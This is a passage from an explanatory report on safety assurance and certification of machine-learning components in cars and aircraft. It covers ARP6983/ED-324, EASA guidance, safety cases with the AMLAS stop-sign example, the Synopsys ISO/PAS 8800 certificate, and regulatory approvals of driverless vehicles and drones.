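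The new standard is ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. It follows the W-shaped process for data, training and implementation. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave a target publication date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Documents due six months later will provide supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

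After the standard is published, an authority still has to recognise it before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. The FAA took 19 months to recognise DO-178C. A similar delay after December 2026 would last until July 2028.

EASA has gone furthest among the authorities. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, it sorted AI systems by the human's role in their operation (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers or analyses information with no direct link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the software levels of DO-178C and the SAE levels for cars.

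EASA expects the applicant to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the model on normal, abnormal and borderline cases. Users need enough explanation to understand the system's limits. People who are supposed to supervise it need workable alerts, training and ways to override it, and EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The agency also expects more evidence when people rely more on the AI. For example, engineers who use an AI tool to label training images have to qualify the tool if they trust its labels without checking, but may not need to if they check every label independently.

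EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024, with guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The agency's November 2025 proposal, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, would turn the general principles into detailed specifications.

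The FAA has no equivalent set of proposals. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* (2026) listed no draft policies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

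An American applicant therefore has to negotiate with the FAA. Where the airworthiness rules contain no adequate standard for a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for that aircraft, and it records in issue papers how the applicant will show compliance. A speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes this as building from concrete examples instead of regulating every possibility in advance. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, also wants regulators to start small and add rules only where they find gaps.

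Another speaker in the same article wants authorities to verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it contains a neural network or conventional code. That is workable for a function whose failure would have minor consequences, but no practical test is long enough to verify one that must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

| Document | Gap it fills | Evidence it calls for | Force in October 2026 |
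|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Dangers that arise without a fault | Acceptable risk in known scenarios; few dangerous unknown ones | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of learned components in cars | Requirements, suitable data, safeguards, verification, assurance argument | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 (2023) | No human driver | Safety case for the whole vehicle; independent assessment | Voluntary |
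| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of a complete Level 3 or 4 system | Safe design, verification, validation, activities after release | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Safety management system, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Draft; will bind approvals in countries that apply it |
| AIR6988 (2021) | Explains the gaps in aviation standards | None | Information only |
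| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development process for learned components in aircraft | Records of data, training, model tests and installed software | Draft; could become an accepted means of compliance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Assurance of AI that assists or cooperates with people | Operating conditions, data, model performance, explanations, human role | Guidance |
| EASA proposal (2025) | Common specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Similar subjects, as detailed specifications | Proposal |
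| FAA roadmap (2024) | Principles for approving AI | Agreed for each project | Not binding |

### From prescribed techniques to safety cases

Most of these documents let the developer choose the techniques and require the developer to justify the choice. The software tables in ISO 26262 instead recommend specific techniques. They highly recommend MC/DC at ASIL D, for example, and a developer who achieves it has evidence that an assessor will recognise. In a safety case, the developer would have to state which claim the coverage result supports. For a neural network, it would support only the claim that the tests run all the program's code.

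A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk on certain roads. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test result, a proof or a review. The developer also has to state the argument's assumptions and the conditions in which it holds. Engineers often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them.

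*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators of nuclear power, air-traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases. ISO 26262 requires one too, but a developer can fill much of it with records of the prescribed activities. For a learned component, those records don't cover enough, so the safety case has to rely more on reasoning. This makes assessment harder, because the assessor needs enough expertise to dispute the developer's methods, and two competent assessors may disagree.

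### AMLAS applied to a stop-sign detector

AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers used, gives developers a standard set of partly completed arguments for a machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues, who created it, work through its six stages for a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The example is invented and its figures are illustrative, but it shows where the difficult judgements are.

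In the first stage, the team defines what the component must do for the car. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed, and a false detection could make it stop in front of following traffic. The team sets three requirements based on how often a careful human driver misses a stop sign, how many signs the car will pass, and how many images it will receive of each. The detector must find stop signs on the car's route in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

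These limits depend heavily on the software that receives the detections. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate allows 360 false signs an hour, so the car must not stop because of a detection in a single frame. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, which gives it about 58 frames. If the 5% of misses are scattered, it loses about three frames per sign, which does no harm. But if the team measures the 95% detection rate over all signs together, the detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass.

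In the second stage, the team turns these needs into measures that developers can use in training. It sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes fit. The detector must keep that score across 1,728 combinations of conditions: four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

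Data management comes third. The team writes requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. To be complete, the data must include images of every viable combination of conditions. In the example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

The wording of the relevance requirement is easier to satisfy than its purpose. The detector is for British roads, but the images come from Germany, so the team removes those containing signs that Britain doesn't use. This would satisfy the written requirement, which mentions only the signs. But Germans drive on the right, so in most of the remaining images the stop sign is on the opposite side of the road from where a British driver would expect it.

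In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers choose a common type of network and start from weights trained for a self-driving truck. They train many candidates, test them on the internal data, and select the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They log the reasons for each decision, so an assessor can ask, for instance, why a truck's camera position doesn't matter for a car.

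In the fifth stage, verification, an independent team tests the detector on data that the developers have never seen. The team includes difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. It also increases artificial fog step by step to find where the detector fails. In the illustration, the score drops below 0.90 when the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. To use this result, the team must show that real fog on the car's roads stays below 0.5, which requires converting the scale into metres of visibility.

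The sixth stage covers deployment. The car's computer uses a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification on that computer. They also record assumptions about the camera, the hardware and the surroundings, and plan how to monitor them in service. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the need for monitoring with an AMLAS-assessed system for diagnosing prostate cancer. After doctors began using it, a hazard emerged that the designers hadn't identified. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team re-examined its original hazard analysis.

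The finished argument assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the car. AMLAS can't check that assumption, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with a method for the whole system, such as ISO 21448. AMLAS is also mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety measures, how to justify the data requirements, and how to keep the evidence valid in service.

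### Complete arguments that are wrong

A developer can fill in every box of a safety-case diagram and still reach a false conclusion, as the stop-sign example shows. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of signs found. A detector that finds 90% of signs with perfect boxes and no false detections, but never finds the other 10%, scores exactly 0.90. It meets the second-stage requirement but fails the first-stage requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues say the team must justify the threshold by checking it against all three original requirements, but the diagram would look the same if the team skipped that check or did it badly.

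In September 2006, a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the contractors had missed the dangers that led to the fire and left unresolved more than 40% of the hazards they listed. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

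Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticised the approach more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She recommends that analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe. Paterson and colleagues also warn that copying an argument into an unsuitable setting can have dangerous results. Their templates make the necessary evidence explicit, but a hurried team can fill one in without checking whether it fits.

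This criticism applies to prescribed techniques too, since a developer can achieve full MC/DC on a useless network. In a safety case, the developer has to write down the weak step, so a hostile reader can find it, but this only helps if somebody reads it that way. UL 4600's independent assessment helps if the assessor has access to the data and can reject the argument without losing the client.

### The Synopsys certificate

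In May 2026, Synopsys announced the first product certification under ISO/PAS 8800, after an evaluation by the inspection company SGS TÜV Saar. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) was based on Synopsys's press release. The headline could mislead readers into thinking that a driving system had been certified.

The product is a design block for MACsec, which protects data on a car's Ethernet network. Chip makers license such blocks and build them into their chips. MACsec lets the receiving computer detect whether anyone has altered a message on the way from a sensor. The certificate also concerns the block's timing, because late data can be as harmful as wrong data.

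A network-security block has a conventional design, and engineers can specify its behaviour completely. It uses no training data and performs no recognition, so it avoids the problems that ISO/PAS 8800 was mainly meant to solve. It is connected with AI because learned components depend on the data it carries.

Synopsys supplies the block with a quality manual, an AI safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report. A car maker can use these documents in its own safety case to support the claim that camera images reach the detector intact and on time. It would still have to build the rest of the argument, including the claim that the detector finds pedestrians. The trade report lists "reduced risk in AI and autonomous vehicle programs" among the benefits, but the reduction applies only to communication.

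The certificate is private, like those that inspection companies issue for ISO 26262. A buyer who sees a similar announcement should check which component the assessor examined, under what assumptions, and whether any part of it was trained.

### What authorities have authorised

Learned components are already common in approved cars. Many emergency braking systems, for example, use neural networks to interpret camera images. In countries that apply the UN rules on emergency braking, the approval covers the car and not the network. The authority has the car approach a target vehicle and a pedestrian dummy, and checks that it brakes in time. The tests are the same whether the detector is trained or programmed. The manufacturer also has to explain its safety concept, and can use ISO 26262 work to support that explanation.

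ISO 26262 had a more visible role in Germany's approval of the Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157. The regulation requires auditors of the manufacturer's safety concept to be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448. A manufacturer whose documents follow those standards will have an easier audit. But the authority still decides whether the system meets the regulation, and an ISO 26262 certificate can't replace that decision.

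In California, a driverless taxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy its cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. To obtain the department's permit, a manufacturer must describe where and when its cars can operate, certify that they can't drive themselves outside those conditions, and declare that it has judged them safe based on its own tests. It must also have insurance and a plan for dealing with the police. Neither agency required an ISO 26262 certificate. Sifakis is therefore largely right to call these cars self-certified with respect to their driving software, although the state can refuse or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise.

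The federal government doesn't approve driving software in advance either. In February 2020, NHTSA gave the delivery company Nuro an exemption for a vehicle with no room for people. The exemption concerned the mirrors, windscreen and reversing camera, which the vehicle didn't need or needed in a different form, and the agency didn't certify that the vehicle could drive.

Texas required no permit when Aurora began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Aurora had announced that it had completed a safety case for that route, and Aurora itself judged that the safety case was good enough. Texas has since introduced its own authorisation. In China, Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu permits in August 2022 to carry paying passengers without anyone at the wheel, within designated areas and hours. These permits did not approve the software for use nationwide.

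No civil aviation authority appears to have announced the approval of a neural network for a safety-critical function on a crewed aircraft. The nearest example is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa, for which the FAA has issued a technical standard. Its advice to pilots comes from large tables of numbers that a computer optimised using a statistical model of encounters between aircraft. Nobody wrote the advice rule by rule, and the computer didn't learn it from labelled examples. The tables don't change in service. DO-178C applies to the program that reads the tables. The evidence that the advice is good came from very large numbers of simulated encounters and from flight tests.

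Small drones have been easier to approve. In 2019, the FAA let the Kansas transport department fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, using a camera system from Iris Automation to detect other aircraft. The permission covered a specific operation over a specific area, where a failure would endanger few people. In September 2022, the agency granted Matternet's M2 delivery drone a full type certificate, mainly because repeated flights had demonstrated its durability and reliability. The M2's certification criteria didn't require DO-178C, but Matternet had to verify by testing all the software that could affect safety, control its versions and record its problems.
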